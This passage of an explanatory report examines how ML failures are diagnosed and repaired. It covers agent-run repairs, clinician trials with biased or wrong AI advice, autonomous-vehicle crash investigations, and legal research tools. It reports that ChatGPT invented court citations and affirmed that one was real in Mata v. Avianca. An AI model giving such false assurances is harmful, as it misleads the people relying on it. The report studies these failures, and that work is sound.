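3. **Diagnose.** They write one to three hypotheses about the cause, each with a test that could refute it, and fix the details before running the test.
4. **Verify.** They run the tests and label each hypothesis supported, refuted or inconclusive.
5. **Repair.** They try the least invasive repairs first, such as a new prompt, and compare the best one with the unchanged model on cases they have not used before.

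In one trial, the agents examined a small version of Google's Gemma that answered questions about charts. They took 26 measurements, of which one was associated with errors after statistical screening. To repair the model, they had it transcribe the chart and then refine its reading with a closer view. Accuracy on new cases rose from 49.2% to 79.7%, as the repair corrected 45 answers and made six correct ones wrong.

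A repair can work even when nobody knows why. On questions about audio recordings, the agents raised the same model's accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%, but their tests supported none of the proposed causes, so Liu and colleagues report a repair without a confirmed diagnosis. Across the 12 combinations of model family and input type in the main experiments, the average gain was 5.8 percentage points.

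The evidence for the diagnoses is weaker than the evidence for the repairs. The agents tested their hypotheses on the same cases that had suggested them, so a chance pattern could pass the test. The researchers reused the cases because the failing slices were too small to divide again. They also have not yet compared EvalRx with agents that search for repairs without a diagnosis, so it is unclear how much the diagnosis contributes to the gains.

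People still have to approve any change to the model's weights, any repair more invasive than those they have already allowed, and the model's deployment. Before the agents start, experts also have to choose the cases, check the correct answers and decide how much harm a repair may do. For example, six new errors about charts may be acceptable if the repair corrects 45 others, but six newly missed cancers might not be.

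None of the benchmarks was medical or legal, so the agents did not have to decide whether a cue was legitimate. Suppose they were repairing a model that detects collapsed lungs, using X-rays in which most patients with the condition have a chest drain. Prompting the model to look for a drain could raise its accuracy. The X-rays held back for the final test would come from the same collection, so the repair would pass that test too, although a radiologist would reject it immediately.

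### Who supplies which part

To diagnose a shortcut, someone has to identify a candidate pattern, explain what it means, and judge that the model should not use it. The table shows who did each of these in four cases.

| Case | Found the pattern | Explained its meaning | Judged whether it was legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chest drains | A radiologist reviewing errors | The radiologist | The radiologist |
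| Skin-cancer classifiers | Image generators and dermatologists | Dermatologists | Dermatologists and developers |
| Human rights cases | Decision trees and statistics about the dataset | Developers and a lawyer | The lawyer |
| EvalRx | AI agents | AI agents, as hypotheses | Nobody during the run |

Developers and their software are best placed to suggest cues a model may be relying on, because they can run the model thousands of times and compare the results. Domain experts can also suggest cues, especially ones they see at work every day, such as a chest drain.

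Domain experts help most by explaining what a pattern means, but they often need to know how the dataset was put together. A lawyer can say that having a representative does not decide a human rights complaint, but explaining why the word "representative" predicted the outcome so well required knowing which sections the dataset left out. Similarly, dermatologists could describe a pink tint in the images, but it probably came from the camera or the image processing.

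Judging whether a cue is legitimate depends most on domain expertise, and inspecting the model can't settle the question. Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy on the original data, so developers who rely on that measure may keep a shortcut they should remove. The hardest cues to judge are those with some connection to the task, such as hair that shows where on the body a lesion is. A dermatologist might reasonably use that information, but would want the classifier to work on a patient who had shaved.

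## Trials of whether diagnostics help people catch a faulty model

The dermatologists who audited skin-cancer classifiers compared thousands of images. A doctor on a ward usually has one patient, one output from the model and perhaps a heatmap. The doctor has to decide whether to accept that output, which is a different question from whether the model is faulty, because both faulty and sound models can be right or wrong about a particular patient.

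People judging a model, such as the 200 who rated dog-breed classifiers with planted shortcuts, can check many of its outputs against known answers. Most trials with doctors instead study how a doctor judges a single answer without knowing the right one.

Knowing how a model fails can help with a single answer. The invented collapsed-lung model detects 88% of cases overall but only 60% in patients without a chest drain. Suppose that 10% of the emergency patients who get an X-ray have a collapsed lung, and that the model correctly clears 90% of the others. If it clears a patient who has no drain, the chance that the patient has a collapsed lung is

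(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 4.7%.

A doctor who knows only the 88% figure would calculate 1.5%, and might send the patient home without another scan.

### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized trial in *JAMA* with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians reviewed the symptoms, test results and chest X-ray in nine cases of acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause of each. The cases included two without AI advice, three with advice from a sound model and three with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps explaining the advice.

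The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, because low bone density is a sign of age.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
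| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes in the table are relative to clinicians' accuracy of 73.0% without AI. Heatmaps reduced the loss from the faulty model by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. So they may have prevented more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly did not prevent all of it. A trial of the same design would need more than 4,000 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.3 points. The extra 1.5 points from heatmaps with the sound model could also be due to chance.

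Nearly 67% of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, so many had little reason to be suspicious. The bias was also hard to recognise from one case, where a highlighted collarbone might look like a glitch. A clinician would need to compare several patients to notice that the model gave high ratings to the old ones, but each clinician saw only three biased cases, mixed with sound ones.

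Attribution heatmaps made little difference in a smaller study of brain scans either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, reports a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with both AI advice and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

### Lay people and family doctors

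An explanation may help some readers but not others. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without advice from a model that was right about ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of advice. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy, which averaged 69.7% without it.

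| Advice | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a Grad-CAM map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanations, which came from a version of GPT-4, made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong. They scored best overall because the model was usually right. Compared with the bare answer, they added 4.8 points when the model was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If a model is right with probability a, and people react to it in the same way, written explanations improve accuracy only if

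4.8a > 6.5(1 − a),

which means that a must be above about 58%. On a slice where the model is right less often than that, the same explanations would do harm. An average score for the team of person and model can therefore hide the cases in which an explanation misleads people.

The researchers also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph without a list of options. AI advice raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong advice hardly lowered it. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians, but the physicians named the right disease only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A better test would use dermatologists, or diseases that family doctors usually recognise.

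The researchers also gave this task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise helps, but one of the researchers' measures is doubtful. They labeled participants "deferential" if those participants answered incorrectly every time the model was wrong. A physician with 11.5% accuracy would get two such cases wrong 78% of the time without any advice, so many people with this label may not have known the answer.

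The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that was better able to detect harm. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy even among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%, and lowered it more among inexperienced readers, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Xu and colleagues also varied when the advice appeared. Some participants answered before seeing it, while others saw it with the photograph and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. More people counted as deferential when the advice came first, and the increase was largest (19 points) among physicians whose advice included a written explanation. The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This is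 sensible and easy to follow, but the evidence for it is weak because the measure of deference is doubtful and final accuracy did not improve.

### When a correct answer has a bad map

People can also use an explanation to reject a correct answer. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis*, had eight radiologists read 300 cases alone and then, more than two weeks later, read them again with a model's cancer probability, suggested risk grades and attribution map. The radiologists detected 67.9% of the cancers alone and 74.0% with help. The model detected 84.6% but raised more false alarms than they did.

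Three cases give mixed evidence on whether a map that radiologists think is wrong harms their diagnoses. In the first, the model correctly rated a lesion as malignant, but seven of the eight radiologists thought its map highlighted the wrong region. Seven kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one changed to malignant. For another malignant lesion, all eight radiologists thought the map was wrong, yet all four junior readers changed from benign to malignant. The third lesion was benign, but the model called it malignant with a map that six readers thought was wrong. Six readers correctly kept their diagnosis of benign.

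The radiologists changed their risk grades mostly in cases where the map covered at least half of the lesion. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the radiologists used the maps to decide when to trust the model. But more than 70% of cases had maps that good, so many of the changes would fall there even if map quality had no effect. Maps may also be better on obvious lesions, where the model's answer is easier to accept. No group saw the model's answers without maps, so the study cannot show what the maps contributed.

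A map that highlights the wrong region is a reason to investigate the model, because it may be relying on a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the model's answer for that patient is wrong, since a shortcut often gives the right answer. A radiologist who distrusts a map would do better to look at the lesion again than to discard the model's answer.

### Written reasoning and imperfect advice

Written reasoning gives a doctor more to check than a heatmap does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

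Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to doctors spotting flaws in the reasoning. The figures on wrong diagnoses give little support to that explanation:

| Output | Followed the model when its diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 25.0–30.6% |
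| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3–80.0% |

(The ranges separate cases with a correct explanation from cases with an incorrect one.) Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the list, but no better than the plain diagnosis. Some of its advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison used fewer cases, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

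A doctor can also improve on bad advice without fully rejecting it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first checked a model's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But this advantage disappeared in the complex cases where doctors most want help, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

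The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. A panel of five experts had rated every combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the model, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

This result does not by itself show good judgement, because physicians without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, so ignoring the model completely would also have beaten it. The difference between 56.3% and 47.1% was not statistically significant. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often picked a treatment one step away from it, such as a little more fluid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. But physicians moved towards the model's exact recommendation about as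 much when it was poor as when it was good.

Physicians who saw only a list of treatments to avoid, a format meant to leave them more freedom, chose optimally 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. The model gave no reasons in either format, so the trial is evidence about how to present advice, not about explanations.

### Fraud analysts at work

An experiment can better resemble ordinary work if people do their usual job on real cases. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) had three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer review real past transactions. The analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is simpler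 than a deep network. Its explanations listed the six features that most affected the fraud score.

The researchers measured money as well as accuracy:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions ÷ revenue from perfect decisions.

Approving a fraudulent $100 order counted as a loss of $300, to cover fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining an honest $100 order counted as a loss of $80 rather than $100, because the customer might pay another way. The table shows five of the seven conditions, each with 500 transactions.

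| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 | 76.6% |
| Plus the model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 82.2% |
| Plus SHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 | 81.9% |
| Plus LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Plus random features as the explanation | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |

LIME explains an output by fitting a simple model to similar inputs. The score made analysts faster and more accurate. They were more accurate mainly because they declined fewer honest customers, so regret hardly changed. Explanations slowed them down again and did not significantly improve any measure of their decisions, and random features did about as well as real explanations.

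The analysts felt that the real explanations helped. They were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% with LIME. They rated the information as poorer when the features were random, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were no worse. Asking a hospital's doctors whether they like an explanation therefore does not measure whether it improves their diagnoses.

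The three analysts saw the conditions in sequence, and the one with random features came near the end, when they had more practice. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% with SHAP. This difference could be due to chance, but it would matter if it were real.

An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had results more favourable to explanations. Seeing the model's score made the analysts less accurate, but adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. In that experiment, half of the transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the real review queue, and the analysts could not escalate a case. Amarasinghe and colleagues think these differences could explain why the results changed. Medical trials often use unrealistic proportions too, and half of the AI advice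 in them may be wrong.

### Describing where a model fails

People who judge a whole model have to find a pattern in its errors and describe it correctly. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether slice discovery helps with this. They ran two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on the results of a network that detects objects in photographs, using five objects that included trains and broccoli. The algorithms produced 40 slices, and the researchers added 20 groups of randomly chosen errors for comparison.

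The study worked as follows:

1. Fifteen computer science students with some training in machine learning each viewed 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them.
2. For each group, a student saw 20 images and wrote a hypothesis about where the network failed, such as "broccoli on pizza". This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group.
3. The researchers searched for more images that fitted each description and checked them by hand.
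4. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that object in general.

They found enough images, at least 15, to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. That difference is good evidence that slice discovery can help people, but even with Domino more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong. It is also uncertain whether some hypotheses were right, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 15 images typically varies by about 12 points by chance.

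When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice fitted the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all slices from the two algorithms. The images in a slice can share a feature that does not cause the errors. Suppose, for example, that a network misses 10% of trains, whether or not there is snow, and the collection has 200 photographs of trains in snow. An algorithm that looks for similar errors may put the 20 missed trains into one slice. People who see it will probably think that snow is the problem, because the slice leaves out the 180 snowy trains that the network detected.

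The students also disagreed. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices, and they wrote three different ones for 30%. A developer who asks one colleague to interpret a slice may get an answer that another would not give. Johnson and colleagues suggest treating the disagreement as a source of ideas, which makes sense if someone tests the ideas on new images.

The students knew about machine learning but had no special knowledge of the subject matter, though understanding trains requires none. With X-rays, a radiologist might do better by recognising what a chest drain means, or worse by settling too quickly on a familiar explanation. The 44 hypotheses that the researchers could not check are also a concern, because failure may be dangerous for a rare group of patients.

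In three experiments, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found that telling users how a model performs on particular groups of cases can improve the joint accuracy of the users and the model, partly because users can correct the model on cases that match a known failure. Such descriptions are a promising alternative to explaining every answer, but they have to be correct. A false warning that a model fails in snow, for example, would lead people to overrule good answers.

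### Better training or better warnings

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that clinicians might need more training with explanations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a later trial, held in Pakistan in 2025, of physicians who already had some training in AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free advice.

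So physicians could still be misled by a faulty model after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. A general course may also be the wrong kind of training, since a doctor can know that language models make mistakes and still be unable to tell which answer is wrong.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. The second group scored significantly higher.

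This is encouraging, but the warnings may work less well in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors in the advice, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light could be green despite the error.

Natural errors also affect doctors differently from planted ones, because a model tends to fail on cases that doctors find hard too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its wrong answer in 93. In 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so the matches don't necessarily show blind trust. Only the other 12 went from right to wrong with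 the model's help, while 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right.

Jabbour and colleagues' finding is just as worrying in light of the pathologists' result. A shortcut can make a model fail on easy cases, such as an 80-year-old whose lungs are plainly clear, and mislead a doctor who would otherwise have made the correct diagnosis. But the 11-point drop measures the harm on cases where the model was biased, so the overall harm in a hospital would depend on how many of its patients are such cases.

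Trials that use written cases may not show how doctors would behave on a real ward, where a doctor who doubts the model can examine the patient again or order a test. Doctors there may be more careful because mistakes have consequences, but they may also be busier and check less. Someone who uses the same model for months might learn its weaknesses, or might stop looking for errors after a long run of correct answers. A trial of six or 12 cases cannot show which effect is stronger. The results also may not apply to safety drivers, who have a second or two to decide whether to take over and no time to study an explanation.

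Researchers could test whether training or explanations would change the result by randomly assigning doctors to receive neither, one or both, and using a model with a fault that arose naturally. They would need to report the doctors' accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. They could also ask the doctors at the end what was wrong with the model, because some might reject wrong answers without noticing the fault behind them, and others might identify the fault but still accept a wrong answer.

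## Investigations of failures in deployed systems

After a crash or a bad court filing, investigators start from the failure and work back to its cause, whereas trials with doctors start from a fault that researchers chose or planted. The result resembles a medical case report, which describes one patient in detail. A single case proves that a failure can happen, and good records may show why it did, but working out how often it happens also requires counting the occasions when nothing went wrong.

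### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, had unusually good access to the evidence. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber gave investigators a playback of the sensor data and a record of how the software had interpreted it. The investigators also had video from inside the car. The table shows their reconstruction.

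| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
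| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. Those positions would have shown the woman moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software also predicted each object's path from how objects of that type usually move. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and an unknown object would stay still, but it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

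The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the woman already required harder braking than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting in an emergency, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause sudden braking. If it could no longer avoid a crash after that second, it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at the limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph, according to a rough calculation that assumes the brakes took full effect at once.

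The safety operator was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

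Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times. Even if every trip had used the same software and none had been fatal, the 3/n rule would only have ruled out a death rate above about one in 17,000 trips. But Uber did not need a crash to learn about this hazard, because operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and had trained for it.

Investigators also looked at what might have prevented the crash. Uber's software switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated the crash with that system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed. This version braked more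 than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result is weak evidence that the new software was safe in general, because Uber's engineers knew the details of the crash when they changed the software.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

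Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and their findings appeared in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and lost track of the woman. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision but dangerous when someone is under the car. A test that ended at impact would have missed this failure.

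The investigation also found that Cruise staff played video of the collision in meetings with regulators but did not point out the dragging. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Investigators often depend on a company for its sensor records, so a misleading first account can delay a diagnosis.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision causing death or serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range shows how little can be inferred about a rate from a single crash. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, long before the updated cars had driven far enough to test the change.

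### Waymo and school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so. Media reports prompted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the regulator that oversees recalls, to open an investigation in October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

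Waymo gave its own diagnosis in a recall filing, which NHTSA released as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature that moves the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove the car on.

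The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Testing only the new predictions could therefore have missed the problem, even if they were more accurate on average. A search of simulated scenarios could have found it, but only if the search included school buses and ran the whole system. The filing does not explain why Waymo's pre-release tests missed the problem.

Waymo later found through its monitoring that the first known case occurred on 22 September. The company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

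The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. One of these, on 12 January, had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

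At least two failure modes can therefore lead a vehicle to pass a stopped school bus. Changing the software's priorities could prevent the first, but not the second, in which a remote worker gives a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

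In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the software fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the review covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the two months before a fix and 45 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved.

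To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period. Outsiders can't calculate even a monthly rate, because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

A lack of citations doesn't establish that there were no violations, since somebody has to record a violation before the police can act on it. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing cars. Education Week (2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district said it had no documented incidents around its buses, which could reflect safer driving or less recording. The raw counts also don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on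 12 January.

Waymo has since issued two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had fixed before it filed the recall. The other concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo recorded 11 such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, without collisions or injuries. It has no final repair yet and has taken its cars off freeways. Keeping them off freeways prevents the failure whatever its cause, so it is a good temporary remedy but provides no evidence about the diagnosis.

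### Which part failed

The table separates what the software got wrong about its surroundings from the rules it followed and the decisions people made.

| Case | Perception or prediction | Rules and surrounding software | People and management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Label kept changing | Discarded earlier positions and delayed braking | Distracted operator, weak oversight |
| Cruise, 2023 | Mistook the type of impact and lost track of the woman | Pulled over after the collision | Did not point out the dragging to regulators |
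| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Concluded that the car was blocking the bus | Put clearing the way above staying stopped | None identified in the recall filing |
| Waymo, January 2026 | Asked for help in identifying the signals | Accepted the answer | Remote worker gave the wrong answer |

A deep network is most likely to be at fault in the first column, but none of these official accounts establishes that one was. The NTSB mentions machine learning when discussing how companies develop driving systems, but its timeline does not show why the label kept changing. To find out, investigators would have to run the classifier on altered versions of the scene or examine its internal values.

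A developer might not need that explanation to prevent another crash. Keeping the woman's earlier positions could have helped even if the system had continued to change her label. Retraining the classifier might have stopped those changes, but the system would still have delayed braking in the next emergency.

### Invented citations and measured error rates

Outsiders can find failures of language models more easily in law, because anyone with access to legal records can check whether a cited case exists. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer yes. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

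The judge could determine what went wrong without access to the model. ChatGPT had produced false citations, and the lawyers had failed to look them up. The lawyers' failure was one of professional practice, which a better model would not correct.

Legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI-invented material had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. These entries cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations courts overlooked. A rise in recorded cases could mean that more lawyers use AI or that more judges check citations.

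In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues measured how often commercial legal research tools hallucinate. In spring 2024, they asked the tools 202 legal questions fixed in advance. These tools give a language model relevant legal documents to use in its answer, which their makers had advertised as a way to keep the model from making things up. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

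| Tool, spring 2024 | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 43% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for Lexis+ AI and 6 for Westlaw, so the difference between them is unlikely to be due to chance. Ask Practical Law AI was less useful than the tool it tied with, because it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

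These rates include errors that rarely appear in court records, such as citing a real decision that doesn't support the claim. A judge who only checks that the case exists would miss them. But the researchers chose some questions to be difficult, including some with false premises, so the rates may be different in a lawyer's ordinary work.

The figures are also more than two years old. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI published a comparison of three other legal tools and ChatGPT with human lawyers. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall on its research questions, and the lawyers scored 69%. This suggests that AI research tools had become competitive with lawyers on such questions. The comparison does not show how much any product in the earlier study had improved, because the products, questions and scoring were different.

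### Reports about medical devices

Hospitals and manufacturers report problems with medical devices to a public database run by the US Food and Drug Administration. In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. Machine learning includes more than deep networks, and a report may not include the kind of model a device uses.

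Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. A poor scan can produce a wrong output even if the model works as designed, so improving the model would not always be the right fix. Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm.

These percentages describe only the reported events. A device that stops working is easy to notice and report. If a model misses a collapsed lung because the patient has no chest drain, the doctor may see it as an isolated error, or may miss the collapse too. The database is therefore especially likely to omit failures that external validation and slice discovery can reveal.

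Recalls can be measured against a clearer total, the number of authorised devices. Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues (2025) found that 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by November 2024, or about 6%, had been involved in a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures do not give a failure rate for the models, because a recall can concern any part of a device, and a faulty model that nobody has noticed will not lead to one.

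### Medicare's screening pilot

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a pilot called WISeR in January 2026. In six states, private companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments, including some knee operations and implanted nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before payment. A clinician must confirm any denial based on medical need. The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves. The public description of the pilot does not establish whether their systems are deep networks.

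A doctor whose request is refused sees the denial and its stated reason, but not the model's recommendation. The refusal could result from an error by the model, Medicare's own coverage rules, a missing document or the clinician's judgement. The payment arrangement could also encourage a company to set its system too strictly, which would be a fault of management even if the model worked as intended.

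Successful appeals would prove that some denials were wrong, but the success rate on appeal is a poor estimate of the error rate across all denials. Suppose a company denies 1,000 requests, and doctors appeal 100 of the denials and win 80. The success rate on appeal is 80%, but anywhere from 8% to 98% of all the denials could be wrong, because nobody has reviewed the other 900.

Independent doctors could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of all the denials. To find out whether the model was responsible, they would also need its original recommendations and permission to run it on altered requests.
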